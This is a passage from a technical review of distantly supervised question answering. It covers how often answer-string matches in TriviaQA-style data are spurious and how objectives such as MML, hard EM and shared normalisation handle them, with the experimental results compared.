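Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. They labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, taken from four question-answering datasets, none of them TriviaQA or SearchQA. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93.0% of the human labels.

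They also tested the string rule on the same 115 items, and it was right on 80.9%. Of the contexts that contained the recorded answer, 87.0% were sufficient and the other 13% were spurious matches. Only 75.8% of the sufficient contexts contained the recorded answer, so the rule missed support more often than it matched spuriously. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so these rates may not hold for ordinary search results.

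Their definition also doesn't require a page to support the recorded answer. A page that clearly states a wrong answer counts as sufficient, because the judge doesn't see the recorded answer. A judge checking distant supervision labels would need to see it. The researchers tested an older model that is given the recorded answer and checks whether the context implies it. When this model accepted a context, it was right 93.8% of the time, but it found only 72.6% of the sufficient contexts.

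Even 93% accuracy would leave many errors in a large dataset. Suppose 75% of pages support their answers and a judge is right 93% of the time on both supporting and unsupporting pages. About 18% of the pages it rejected would then support their answers.

Asai and colleagues checked a smaller judge model that is given the answer. For 50 Natural Questions development questions, they read up to two passages per question that the judge had accepted and two that it had rejected even though they contained the answer string. They agreed with 95% of the acceptances and 96% of the rejections. This is high agreement on the difficult cases, although the researchers were checking their own system. Because they read similar numbers of accepted and rejected passages, the results don't show how common spurious matches are.

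*Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' choices with evidence that people had marked. For Natural Questions, each question came with ten passages, one of them the marked evidence. When ChatGPT judged one passage at a time, it accepted 93.0% of the marked passages, but only 22.4% of the passages it accepted were marked. When it chose from the whole list, the figures were 73.0% and 57.2%. The other nine passages lacked the correct answer, because the researchers had either picked them for that reason or replaced the answer with another name. The test therefore does not measure whether a model would reject a passage that contains the right answer without supporting it.

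A judge can also reach different verdicts on the same text. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model twice judged a text about the band Metallica. In one run, it found the text insufficient because the text gave the band's total earnings for 2004 but not the share from touring. In the other, it accepted the text as stating that the band earned $43.1 million from its 2004 tour. The paper proposes asking the model what is missing and then checking the text for it.

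Some judges assess several documents together. *TRIO* (2026), a retrieval system, trains a judge to label a question's search results as sufficient or insufficient as a whole. This label can help decide whether to search again, but it doesn't identify which document supports the answer. A dataset like TriviaQA's web part needs a label for each document.

The table puts the human checks side by side. The intervals assume random samples.

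| Check | Text judged | Sample | Share with support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, Wikipedia | Articles with the answer string, found through entities in the question | 986 questions | 79.7% | 77–82% |
| Joshi and colleagues, web | Search results with the answer string | 1,345 questions | 75.4% | 73–78% |
| Kandpal and colleagues | General text that mentions the question's main entity and the answer | 300 documents | 33%, or 60% including partly relevant text | 28–39% for the 33% |
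| Asai and colleagues | Top three retrieved passages, where they contain the answer string | 20 questions | 70% | 46–88% |
| Joren and colleagues | Contexts with the answer string, from a deliberately hard set | About 54 of 115 contexts | 87.0% | 75–95% |

### What hand checks leave open

None of these checks measures how often an individual mention supports the answer. According to *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017), the answer or one of its aliases occurs almost 15 times in the average TriviaQA document. A document passes the annotator's test if just one of those mentions supports the answer. Clark and Gardner give the example of a question about the British general killed at Khartoum in 1885. Their text names Gordon four times, but only the mention in "killing Gordon and the other defenders" directly answers the question.

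The TriviaQA annotator read only development and test questions, so the training data is unchecked. Because Joshi and colleagues split the questions at random, the support rate should be roughly the same in the training data, which would mean that about 130,000 of the 528,979 web training documents do not support their answers. The support rate is probably lower when researchers train on only part of each document, as Clark and Gardner did with paragraphs of up to 400 words.

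An error rate also doesn't measure how much the errors harm a model. If the unsupported documents have little in common, a model may learn mostly from those that do support the answer. If many of them are cast lists like the one with Paris Berelc, it may learn to accept any name in a cast list as the answer. Both cases could produce the same 75%, so measuring the harm requires training models on the data.

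## Theory: where wrong labels come from and how training objectives treat them

A simple calculation of how often an answer string appears by chance explains part of why the hand checks found different rates of spurious matches. The harm that wrong labels do depends on the training objective, the function that training optimizes.

### How chance matches add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a search returns 100 passages for a question, and 10 of them support the answer and contain the answer string. If the string also appears by chance in 5% of the other 90 passages, there are 4.5 spurious matches on average, so 10 of 14.5 matches, or 69%, are sound. If it appears by chance in 20% of them, there are 18 spurious matches on average and only 36% of matches are sound, even though the search is equally good.

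In general, if S of N passages support the answer and contain the string, and c is the chance rate in the rest, then

share of sound matches = S / (S + c(N − S)).

Finding the answer string in a passage multiplies the odds that the passage supports the answer by 1/c, where c is the chance rate, the probability that a passage that doesn't support the answer contains the string anyway. The factor is 20 when c is 5%, but only 5 when c is 20%, so a common answer like "soup" causes more errors than a distinctive one like "The Guns of Navarone".

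"Chance" is a loose word here, because a search engine picks text on the subject of the question. A search about the pianist Clara Schumann will return many pages that name her husband Robert without mentioning their marriage. A name that is rare on the web can therefore have a high chance rate among the passages a search returns.

Accepting aliases raises the rate of chance matches. If an answer has four accepted strings, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing, at least one of them appears in 18.5% of the unsupportive passages, and the share of sound matches falls from 69% to 37%. Restoring the share to 69% would require the aliases to match about 19 supporting passages that the original string missed. Assuming independence somewhat overstates this drop, since a passage that uses one name for a person often uses another too.

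Retrieving more passages has a similar effect, because a good retriever ranks most of the supporting passages near the top. Suppose only 2 of the next 100 passages support the answer, and the chance rate is still 5%. They add 4.9 spurious matches, so only 29% of the new matches are sound, and the share over all 200 passages drops to 56%. The drop may be smaller when the answer is a distinctive name, which should appear less often in passages further from the subject. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022), which studies a reader that combines up to 100 passages, names false positives as a drawback of reading more text, although its own reader kept improving with more passages.

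The share of matches that are sound can't be worked out from the number of matches alone. Wang and colleagues counted 14.8 matches per 100 sentences in Quasar-T. If 12 of those sentences support the answer and about 3% of the rest match by chance, 81% of the matches are sound. If 5 support the answer and about 10% of the rest match by chance, 34% are sound. Both cases give about the same total, so only reading the passages can show which is closer.

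### Treating the correct mention as unknown

Even when a passage supports the answer, the answer string may occur in it several times, and the label doesn't record which occurrence answers the question. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) treats the correct mention as a latent variable, which the model must infer.

Let z₁, z₂, …, zₙ be the mentions of the accepted answer strings in a text, in order. An extractive reader, which copies its answer from the text, scores every position as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum. The probability of a mention, P(z), is its start probability times its end probability.

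If an annotator had marked the correct mention z*, training would minimise −log P(z*). Because the correct mention is unmarked, researchers have used several substitutes for this loss. The table gives each substitute and the weight a training step gives to raising each mention's log-probability.

| Objective | Loss to minimise | Weight on mention zᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| First match | −log P(z₁) | 1 for the first mention, 0 for the others |
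| All matches | −[log P(z₁) + … + log P(zₙ)] | 1/n, if averaged over the mentions |
| MML | −log [P(z₁) + … + P(zₙ)] | P(zᵢ) divided by the total for all n mentions |
| Hard EM | −log of the largest P(zᵢ) | 1 for the most probable mention, 0 for the others |

Joshi and colleagues trained their neural baseline for TriviaQA on the first match. Clark and Gardner used a form of MML, and Min and colleagues proposed hard EM. Here "EM" stands for expectation–maximization, not exact match. Expectation–maximization alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model.

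The weights come from work on semantic parsing, which translates sentences into programs. The training data often give only the correct result, not the program. Many wrong programs happen to produce that result, just as many irrelevant mentions happen to match the answer. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) showed that MML weights each candidate in proportion to the probability that the model already gives it. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) then derived MML and several other methods from one update formula. The methods differ only in how they weight the candidates and which alternatives they penalize.

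### The Robert Schumann document

Min and colleagues give an example with the question "Which composer did pianist Clara Wieck marry in 1840?" The document names Robert Schumann six times. The first mention describes him as a German composer and music critic, and the third is about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Only the fourth, "Her husband was the composer Robert Schumann", answers the question.

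Suppose a partly trained reader gives the fourth mention a probability of 0.10 and each of the other five 0.05. The six mentions total 0.35, and the other 0.65 is on unrelated words. The left half of the table below shows how each objective divides its signal. MML, for example, gives 29% of its signal (0.10/0.35) to the right mention and 14% to each wrong one.

The right half swaps two of the probabilities, so that the first mention has 0.10 and the fourth has 0.05. A reader could realistically make this mistake, because the question asks for a composer and the opening sentence says that Schumann was one.

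| Objective | Right mention leads: signal to right / wrong mentions | Wrong mention leads: signal to right / wrong mentions |
|---|---|---|
| First match | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| All matches | 17% / 83% | 17% / 83% |
| MML | 29% / 71% | 14% / 86% |
| Hard EM | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

Training on the first match is wrong in both cases, because it ignores what the reader has learned. Training on all matches always gives the right mention a sixth of the weight in the loss. That loss is lowest when all six mentions have the same probability, so a reader that minimised it would rate the *Seinfeld* sentence as highly as the one about Clara's husband.

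MML lets the reader favour some mentions over others, but doesn't ensure that it favours the right one. Min and colleagues object that the loss can reach zero when all the probability is on any subset of the mentions, even a subset of wrong ones. They also point out that MML maximises the sum of the mentions' probabilities, whereas the reader usually returns the single most probable mention.

Hard EM puts the entire training signal on one mention, which is ideal when that mention is the right one. This fits the assumption that only one mention answers the question. Min and colleagues argue that the assumption usually holds, and that even when several mentions are relevant, one often fits best. But Cheng and colleagues think correct answers in TriviaQA often have several relevant mentions. If they are right, hard EM discards useful evidence in those documents.

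### How an early error can lock in

The right-hand half of the table shows the danger of hard EM. The six mentions compete for probability, so giving all the weight to one also pushes the others down. If the reader had a single score for each possible answer, one training step would change each score in proportion to its weight minus its current probability. Under hard EM, a step that raised the score of the wrong leader by 0.90 would lower the score of the right mention by 0.05, and the leader would go from 2 times as probable as the right mention to 5.2 times.

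The wrong leader is then even more likely to be the target at the next step. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in the neighbouring field of partial-label learning, where each training example has a set of candidate labels, one of which is true. According to the paper, training on the candidate with the lowest loss can stay on a wrong label to the end if it starts there. The proposed remedy is to spread the weight over all the candidates and gradually shift it towards the more probable ones.

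MML is milder but has the same tendency. In the Schumann example, it raises the score of the leading wrong mention by 0.19 and that of the right mention by 0.09, so after one step the wrong mention is 2.2 times as probable as the right one. Guu and colleagues call this "the rich get richer". If a spurious candidate is 100 times as probable as the correct one, about 99% of the MML training signal goes to the spurious one.

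To correct this, Guu and colleagues raise each MML weight to a power β and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. With β = 0, all candidates have equal weight, as in training on all matches. β = 1 gives the MML weights, and as β grows beyond 1 the weights approach those of hard EM. The three objectives therefore differ in how strongly the weights depend on the reader's current predictions. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β, when the model is still unreliable, and raising it towards 1 later.

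Min and colleagues also mix objectives to prevent early commitment. At step *t* they use MML with probability min(*t*/τ, 1), where τ is a constant, and hard EM otherwise. As printed, the schedule starts with pure hard EM and ends with pure MML, so it protects least against early commitment when the reader is least reliable. The reverse order would fit their stated purpose better, so the formula may be a mistake.

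Lock-in is not inevitable, because each document is only a small part of the training data. Guu and colleagues note that correct candidates tend to follow a consistent pattern across examples, while spurious ones may not, so the spurious signals can cancel out. For example, many documents will connect "marry" in a question with "husband" or "wife" in the text, but few will connect it with *Seinfeld*. In one example from Min and colleagues, the question asks for the difference between two numbers, and the answer is 34 − 24 = 10. The model trained with hard EM at first ranked the spurious sum "eight + two" higher, but ranked the right calculation first by step 2,000. The model trained with MML took between 8,000 and 16,000 steps to do the same.

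The cancelling works less well when the wrong mentions have a pattern of their own. For example, the opening sentence of nearly every encyclopedia article names the subject and states what kind of thing it is. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) gives a formal version of this concern for partial-label learning, where a standard condition is that no wrong label accompanies the right one every time. The analogy is loose, since a mention is a place in a text and not a fixed category. Still, if the opening sentence matches every time a later sentence gives the evidence, the matches alone can't teach a reader to prefer the later one.

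### Three assumptions about where the correct mention is

Cheng and colleagues sort the objectives by what they assume about a document divided into paragraphs. Let Zₖ be the set of matching mentions in paragraph *k*. In its MML form, each assumption gives a quantity to maximise:

1. Every match is correct: add up log P(z) over every match in every paragraph.
2. Every matching paragraph has a correct mention: for each such paragraph, add up P(z) over Zₖ and take the logarithm, then add up the logarithms.
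3. The document has a correct mention: add up P(z) over all the matches in the document, then take one logarithm.

The hard EM versions replace the sums of probabilities in the second and third with the largest probability, so the choice between MML and hard EM is separate from the choice of assumption.

Cheng and colleagues compare the assumptions on three properties. Coverage is how many of the relevant mentions the reader can learn from, quality is how free the labels are from irrelevant matches, and strength is how directly the labels point to particular mentions. The last column applies the assumptions to the Joan Rivers document, which has four matches in three paragraphs. Two are correct, and the match in the second paragraph is only a book title.

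| Assumption | Coverage | Quality | Strength | Joan Rivers document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every match is correct | High | Low | High | 4 training signals, 2 of them sound |
| Every matching paragraph has a correct mention | Medium | Medium | Medium | 3 training signals, 2 of them sound |
| The document has a correct mention | Low | High | Low | 1 training signal, and it is sound |

No assumption is best on all three, so the choice depends on the data. When matching paragraphs almost always support the answer, the third assumption discards training signals for little gain in quality. When many do not, as in TriviaQA, some of the signals it discards are wrong. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who found that the third assumption worked best on TriviaQA and the second worked best on a dataset of story summaries with cleaner labels.

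A further choice is whether to apply the sums to whole mentions or to start and end positions separately. Clark and Gardner sum the probabilities of all matching starts, and then do the same for the ends:

start loss = −log [ (sum of e^score over matching starts) / (sum of e^score over all positions) ].

This can reward pairing the start of one mention with the end of another. In the Schumann document, 21 pairs of a matching start and a matching end are in the right order, but only 6 are mentions. The other 15 are long stretches of text that begin and end with the composer's name. Clark and Gardner limit answers to eight words, which removes such stretches from the output. Kedia and colleagues avoid the problem in training by giving each start–end pair its own score.

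### Why probabilities must cover the whole document

Only the third assumption lets a reader ignore the paragraph with the book title, and only if the probabilities sum to 1 across all the paragraphs together. Many readers instead process each paragraph separately and make the probabilities sum to 1 within it. The loss for the second paragraph of the Joan Rivers document then depends only on that paragraph, so the reader can reduce it only by giving more probability to the book title, however strong the evidence is elsewhere.

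With a single total for the document, the reader can reduce the loss under the third assumption to zero by giving all the probability to the two correct mentions and none to the title. Under the second assumption, the objective adds one logarithm for each of the three matching paragraphs, and the sum is highest when each paragraph gets a third of the probability. Even with a single total, the reader would still have to give a third of its probability to the title.

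Separate totals also make scores from different paragraphs impossible to compare because, as Clark and Gardner point out, adding the same constant to every score in a paragraph leaves its probabilities unchanged. Suppose the two candidates in one paragraph score 2 and 0, and the two in another score 12 and 10. With separate totals, the better candidate in each paragraph has a probability of 88%. With a shared total, the candidate scoring 12 still has 88%, but the one scoring 2 has less than 0.01%. Training with separate totals never corrects such a difference, although the model uses these scores to choose between paragraphs.

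Clark and Gardner suspect a second cause. A reader trained only on paragraphs that contain an answer can learn shortcuts that work only when an answer is present. One of their readers, asked "Who was Warsz?", was less confident in the correct "nobleman" than in "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw. Their remedy, shared normalisation, divides each exponentiated score by the total over all the paragraphs sampled from the same document:

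P(start at token *a* of paragraph *p*) = e^s(a, p) / (sum of e^s(i, j) over every token *i* of every sampled paragraph *j*).

They sample two paragraphs at a time, including some without the answer string, so the comparison covers the whole document only over many training steps. Later readers compare many retrieved passages at once. *UnitedQA* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same lead author, adds two objectives together. One applies hard EM with probabilities normalised across all the passages, and the other applies MML to each passage separately and lets the reader find no answer there. This should combine some of the coverage of the second assumption with the quality of the third.

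### When nothing in the document supports the answer

Every objective so far assumes that at least one match is correct. If a document contains the answer string but doesn't support the answer, every candidate is wrong, yet their weights still sum to 1. First match rewards a wrong mention, hard EM rewards the most probable wrong mention, and the other two divide the reward among wrong mentions. Using a single total over the document doesn't help, because the document has no correct mention for the reader to prefer. Joshi and colleagues estimate that this could apply to up to a quarter of the documents in TriviaQA.

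Researchers on relation extraction met the same limit after adopting Riedel and colleagues' assumption that at least one sentence about a pair of entities expresses their relation. *Cross-relation Cross-bag Attention for Distantly-supervised Relation Extraction* (2018) reports a hand check in which 31% of the sets of sentences contained no correctly labelled sentence. *Distant Supervision Relation Extraction with Intra-Bag and Inter-Bag Attentions* (2019) proposes combining several sets into one training example, so that the model can give less weight to a set in which every sentence is wrongly labelled. Pooling a question's documents, as TriviaQA does for Wikipedia articles, has a similar effect.

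Unsupported documents also have more influence than their number suggests. In the simplified reader with one score per possible answer, a training step under any of the four objectives raises the scores of the matching mentions by a net amount proportional to 1 − T, where T is their total probability. Suppose a well-trained reader correctly gives the matches in an unsupported document a total probability of only 0.02, and gives those in a supported document 0.90. The net increases are then proportional to 0.98 and 0.10, so the wrong label raises scores almost ten times as much as the right one. As the reader gets better at recognising evidence, a larger share of its training signal comes from mislabelled documents.

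Guu and colleagues compare MML with a reinforcement learning objective that maximises T instead of its logarithm. With that objective, the same two pushes would be about 0.02 and 0.09, so the unsupported document would have much less influence. But examples the reader does poorly on also have little influence, which makes it hard for training to get started. In Guu and colleagues' tests, a model trained with these weights got fewer than 1% of the examples right. They prefer MML because it gives every example the same total weight, which is an advantage only if every example contains a correct candidate.

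A reader can do better if it may answer "none". Clark and Gardner give the reader an extra score, *v*, for this option:

- If the paragraph contains the answer string: loss = −log [ (sum of e^score over the matches) / (e^v + sum of e^score over all spans) ].
- If it doesn't: loss = −log [ e^v / (e^v + sum of e^score over all spans) ].

Because string matching sets the labels, "none" counts as the right answer only for paragraphs that lack the answer string. The loss still penalises the reader for declining to answer on a spurious match. The option may help indirectly, since learning to answer "none" for irrelevant paragraphs without the string may help the reader resist irrelevant paragraphs that contain it. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in their separate-paragraph readers. They leave a "none" option for whole documents to future work, calling the change straightforward.

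Suppose the only labels come from string matching, and the loss for every matching document is −log [T + P(none)], so that both a match and "none" count as correct. A reader can then bring the loss to zero by always answering "none". To prevent this, the objective needs outside information, such as hand-labelled passages or an estimate of how often documents lack support.

For example, if 25% of documents lack support, the loss could be −log [0.75 T + 0.25 P(none)]. Always answering "none" would then give a loss of 1.39 per document, against 0.29 for always choosing a match. But if the reader assigned 0.90 to "none" and 0.02 to the matches, the gradient towards the matches would be only about 0.04, compared with 0.98 under −log T.

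The problem persists in systems that generate answers instead of copying them from a passage. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) treats the relevant passage as a latent variable and trains the retriever and generator on passages that the system selects, much as in EM. A passage gets credit partly for making the known answer more probable. A language model that has memorized the answer may assign it a high probability given almost any passage, so an irrelevant passage can still get credit.

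## Experiments on choosing among several mentions of the answer

Several teams have compared the training objectives by keeping the questions and documents fixed and changing the rule that turns matches into labels. The choice of rule changed scores by half a point to ten points, and the teams disagree about which rule is best.

### Summing over the matches

On the web part of TriviaQA, Clark and Gardner started from their own version of Joshi and colleagues' neural baseline. It takes the opening of each document as input and is trained on one match, drawn at random on each pass through the data. Over many passes, this is roughly the same as giving every match equal weight.

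They then made two changes, separately and together. One was the summed objective, their form of MML. The other replaced the opening of the document with the paragraph whose words best match the question, giving more weight to words that are rare in the document. If the question asks for the largest living subspecies of the tiger, "tiger" will occur all over the document, so "largest" and "subspecies" mostly determine which paragraph is chosen. The table gives EM.

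| | Opening of the document | Paragraph closest to the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Random match** | 50.21 | 53.41 |
| **Summed objective** | 56.22 | 57.20 |

The summed objective alone added 6.0 points, and the better paragraph alone added 3.2. Together they added 7.0 points, less than the 9.2 expected if they had fixed separate problems.

The remedies overlap because both reduce the harm from irrelevant matches. A paragraph that shares the question's rarer words is more likely to discuss what the question asks, so its matches are more often relevant and the summed objective has less to correct. A reader that can already discount irrelevant matches also gains less from a paragraph with fewer of them.

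The better paragraph's remaining benefit probably comes from containing the answer more often, in 85.1% of cases against 83.1%. With the summed objective, the reader was right on about two thirds of the documents whose opening contained the answer, so two more points of coverage should add about 1.4 points of EM. The measured gain was 1.0. With a random match, the expected gain by the same reasoning is 1.2 points, but the measured gain was 3.2. Cleaner training labels presumably account for the other 2 points.

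The amount of training data may have mattered more than either remedy. Clark and Gardner's version of the baseline scored 50.21 before they changed anything, while Joshi and colleagues had reported 41.08. Clark and Gardner think the difference is probably because they trained on all of the roughly 530,000 question-document pairs, whereas Joshi and colleagues used a subset.

Clark and Gardner also tried a loss that treats every position in the text as a separate yes-or-no decision and counts every match as a "yes". On SQuAD, where people had marked the answers, this loss lowered EM by 1.3 points. They report a larger drop on TriviaQA and suspect that noisy labels are the cause. That is plausible, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

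### First match, MML and hard EM

Min and colleagues compared three objectives using the same reader, built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text. They used the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, along with open versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions in which they replaced the supplied documents with paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. They also used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. People wrote the answers in their own words, so a "match" is the stretch of the story's summary most similar to the answer. NarrativeQA is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

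Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with the same reader on Quasar-T and WebQuestions in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*. WebQuestions is a smaller set, and they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs for each of its questions. The table gives test scores from both studies.

| Dataset | Average matches per training question | First match | MML | Hard EM |
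|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia (F1) | 2.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| TriviaQA, open (EM) | 6.7 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Natural Questions, open (EM) | 1.8 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L) | 4.3 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Quasar-T (EM) | 8.1 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 40.7 |
| WebQuestions (EM) | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 18.0 |

Hard EM scores highest on every dataset except WebQuestions, where it trails MML by 0.4 points, or about 8 of the 2,032 test questions. Its lead over MML doesn't grow steadily with the number of matches. On the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, the average is only 2.7 matches, compared with about 15 in a whole document, because Min and colleagues kept only the segments most similar to the question. They therefore tested the objectives on an easier problem than whole documents pose.

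MML helps surprisingly little in Min and colleagues' experiments. It does worse than using the first match on two datasets and barely better on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, whereas Clark and Gardner gained 6 points from a similar objective. The main reason is probably that Clark and Gardner compared the summed objective with a random match, while Min and colleagues compared MML with the first match. Min and colleagues suspect that answers tend to come early in a paragraph, which would make the first match right more often than a random one.

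The gain from hard EM over MML also depends on the type of reader. Min and colleagues ran the same comparison on the numerical questions in DROP, where the reader has to find the calculation that gives the answer. With a BERT reader, exact match rose from 39.7 with MML to 52.8 with hard EM. With an older type of reader, it rose only from 43.8 to 45.0.

### Adding wrong matches on purpose

Min and colleagues also deliberately made the labels on NarrativeQA worse. They accepted every stretch of text whose similarity to the answer was at least as high as the fifth best, rather than only the most similar stretches. This raised the average number of matches from 4.3 to 7.1. MML's score fell from 56.07 to 51.14, while hard EM's fell only from 58.77 to 57.97.

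This is good evidence that MML's performance drops more when the list of candidates gets longer and worse. But the extra candidates are presumably near misses, such as an answer with a word missing or a phrase that shares some of its words, whereas a spurious match in TriviaQA is the exact answer string in a place that doesn't support it. The experiment also doesn't test passages with no support for the answer, because people wrote the NarrativeQA answers for those stories.

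Shao and colleagues found a limit to hard EM's robustness on WikiSQL, where a model has to turn a question about a table into a database query, and many wrong queries happen to return the right result. They trained a model with hard EM on the 10,000 questions with the most candidate queries, 1,555 on average, and it produced the correct query less than 14% of the time. When Min and colleagues trained with hard EM on the full set, 75% of the predicted queries on the development questions exactly matched the annotated ones. Some of the drop must come from having less than a fifth of the data, but another method that Shao and colleagues trained on the same 10,000 questions still got about 46% right.

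That method trains a second model to reproduce the question from a candidate and its context. The reader then trains on the candidate from which the second model best reproduces the question, rather than the one the reader itself is most confident in. For instance, a sentence about an episode of *Seinfeld* gives little help in reproducing a question about whom Clara Wieck married, even if it contains the answer. The method reached an exact-match score of 44.0 on Quasar-T, 3.3 points above hard EM, and 20.4 on WebQuestions, 2.0 points above MML.

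A smaller change to hard EM also helped. It skips a training example unless the reader's confidence in one of the matches exceeds a threshold, which is lowered after each pass through the data. Exact match rose to 41.9 on Quasar-T and 19.0 on WebQuestions. Skipping examples should help when none of the matches is right.

### The order of the annealing schedule

Min and colleagues' printed formula for mixing hard EM and MML starts training with hard EM, the reverse of what the mixture's purpose suggests, and the appendix repeats the formula. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the slides for their conference talk show training that starts with MML and later uses mostly hard EM.

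The appendix also gives scores for different schedules on one dataset. Hard EM scored 55.83 without any mixing, 58.05 when training moved to hard EM over 20,000 steps, and 56.66 when it did so over 40,000 steps. The column is labelled TriviaQA, but the scores seem to belong to NarrativeQA. The best one matches the development score for NarrativeQA, 58.1, and is far from TriviaQA's 66.9. The appendix lists 20,000 steps as the final setting for NarrativeQA and 15,000 for TriviaQA, and the column has no entry for 15,000.

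If that reading is right, hard EM without mixing did no better on NarrativeQA than MML, which scored 55.8 on the same development questions, so its whole advantage there depended on a gradual start. Mixing made no clear difference on DROP, where hard EM scored 52.3 without it and between 51.7 and 52.8 with it.

### Letting paragraphs compete

Cheng and colleagues tested all three assumptions: that every match is a correct mention, that every paragraph with a match contains a correct mention, and that the document contains a correct mention somewhere. They trained a BERT reader on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, using up to eight paragraphs from each document. The reader's probabilities summed to 1 either within each paragraph or across all the paragraphs. The table gives F1 on the development questions, with MML as the objective wherever the correct mention is unknown.

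| Assumption | One total per paragraph | One total for the document |
|---|---|---|
| Every match is correct | 70.4 | 65.2 |
| Every matching paragraph has a correct mention | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| The document has a correct mention | Not possible | 75.3 |

With the same reader, text and matches, document-level F1 differs by ten points between the strictest and loosest interpretations of the labels. On NarrativeQA, where the labels are cleaner, the same three settings gave 59.1, 59.9 and 59.2, so the choice of interpretation hardly mattered.

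The reader does better with separate totals under the first two assumptions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the "none" option, because without it a reader learns to recognise irrelevant paragraphs only under the third assumption.

The scores in the table come from adding up the probabilities of all the mentions of each candidate string and returning the string with the highest total. If the reader instead returns its single most probable mention, the score of 65.2 drops to 55.8, but the score of 75.3 only drops to 75.1. A reader that has learned to treat every match as correct spreads its probability thinly over the matches, so adding up their probabilities undoes part of the damage from bad labels.

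Cheng and colleagues tested whether the third assumption helps most where the labels are worst. They split the development questions by the number of matches in the text and by whether the answer had aliases, then compared the document-level reader with the paragraph-level reader that uses the second assumption.

| Matches in the text | Accepted strings | Questions | Paragraph-level F1 | Document-level F1 | Gain |
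|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | One | 2,585 | 66.8 | 67.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 or fewer | Several | 853 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 1.4 |
| More than 5 | One | 1,149 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 2.9 |
| More than 5 | Several | 3,034 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 2.1 |

The gains are larger on questions with many matches, and Cheng and colleagues take a high number of matches as a sign of noisier labels. But both readers also score about 15 to 20 points higher on these questions. An article that names the answer many times is often about the answer, which makes the question easier and probably makes more of the matches relevant. The number of matches is therefore a poor measure of noise, even though a noise-filtering method should produce this pattern of gains.

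### Why the results on hard EM conflict

Cheng and colleagues found that MML beat hard EM in most settings. Hard EM did better only with a reader that has separate totals for each paragraph and scores whole mentions under the second assumption, and its advantage was larger on NarrativeQA than on TriviaQA. Min and colleagues had also found hard EM better, using exactly that setting, so the two sets of experiments agree where they overlap, but the advantage may not carry over to other readers.

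This is probably because many TriviaQA answers have several useful mentions. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* gives an example in which the first occurrence of the answer is not enough, and the reader also needs other mentions of Krasner, Pollock and the year 1945. Hard EM chooses one mention, so it loses more good evidence across a whole document than within a single paragraph.

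In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, MML always did better than hard EM when the reader scored start and end positions separately. They suggest this is because hard EM may pick the start of one mention and the end of another.

The comparison differs again when the passages come from a search of all of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues found that UnitedQA's mix of hard EM across passages and MML within them scored 62.2 exact match with a BERT reader on the development questions of open TriviaQA, against 60.1 for their earlier combination of MML at both levels. On Natural Questions, the scores were 44.2 and 43.3. Retrieved passages come from many different articles, so more of them may contain the answer only by chance. Hard EM across passages may suit them better because it can ignore most of them.

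Kedia and colleagues found the opposite with a reader that exchanges information between passages while reading them. With MML alone, it scored 52.2 EM on Natural Questions. Adding hard EM to the objective with a weight of only 0.1 lowered the score to between 49.5 and 49.9 across three variants. They suggest that hard EM is more vulnerable to spurious matches when the reader combines passages. They didn't test this explanation, and it conflicts with Min and colleagues' NarrativeQA result, in which hard EM was less affected by bad matches. Neither objective is more robust in general, since the result depends on what the reader compares and on how many of the matches are useful.

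These differences are also small compared with the effects of other choices. On the TriviaQA Wikipedia test set, Cheng and colleagues' best reader scored 75.7 F1 without extra data, and Min and colleagues' hard EM reader scored 67.1. Both used a base-size BERT. Min and colleagues had cut the documents heavily, so the objective doesn't account for all of the 8.6-point gap. But hard EM beat MML by only 1.6 points on the same test set.

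### Training on clean data first

Training a reader first on some correctly marked answers can also help it choose among matches. Cheng and colleagues trained their reader for two passes on SQuAD 2.0, which extends SQuAD with questions the paragraph cannot answer, and then on TriviaQA as before.

| Reader | F1 without SQuAD | F1 with SQuAD first |
|---|---|---|
| One total per paragraph | 73.0 | 74.9 |
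| One total for the document | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Both objectives combined | 75.9 | 76.2 |

The clean data improved the paragraph-level reader by 1.9 points and the document-level reader by 0.2, cutting the gap between them from 2.3 points to 0.6. That makes sense if the clean data and the choice of objective both help a reader learn which matches to ignore. A reader that has already learned to recognise an answer in context starts with better guesses, so the choice of objective matters less.

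The experiment can't show why training on SQuAD 2.0 helped. The dataset has exact answer positions, which distant supervision lacks, and unanswerable questions, which teach a reader to choose "none". It also adds training data. Training on the same number of extra questions with string-matched labels would have helped to separate these effects.

### Accepting more names for the answer

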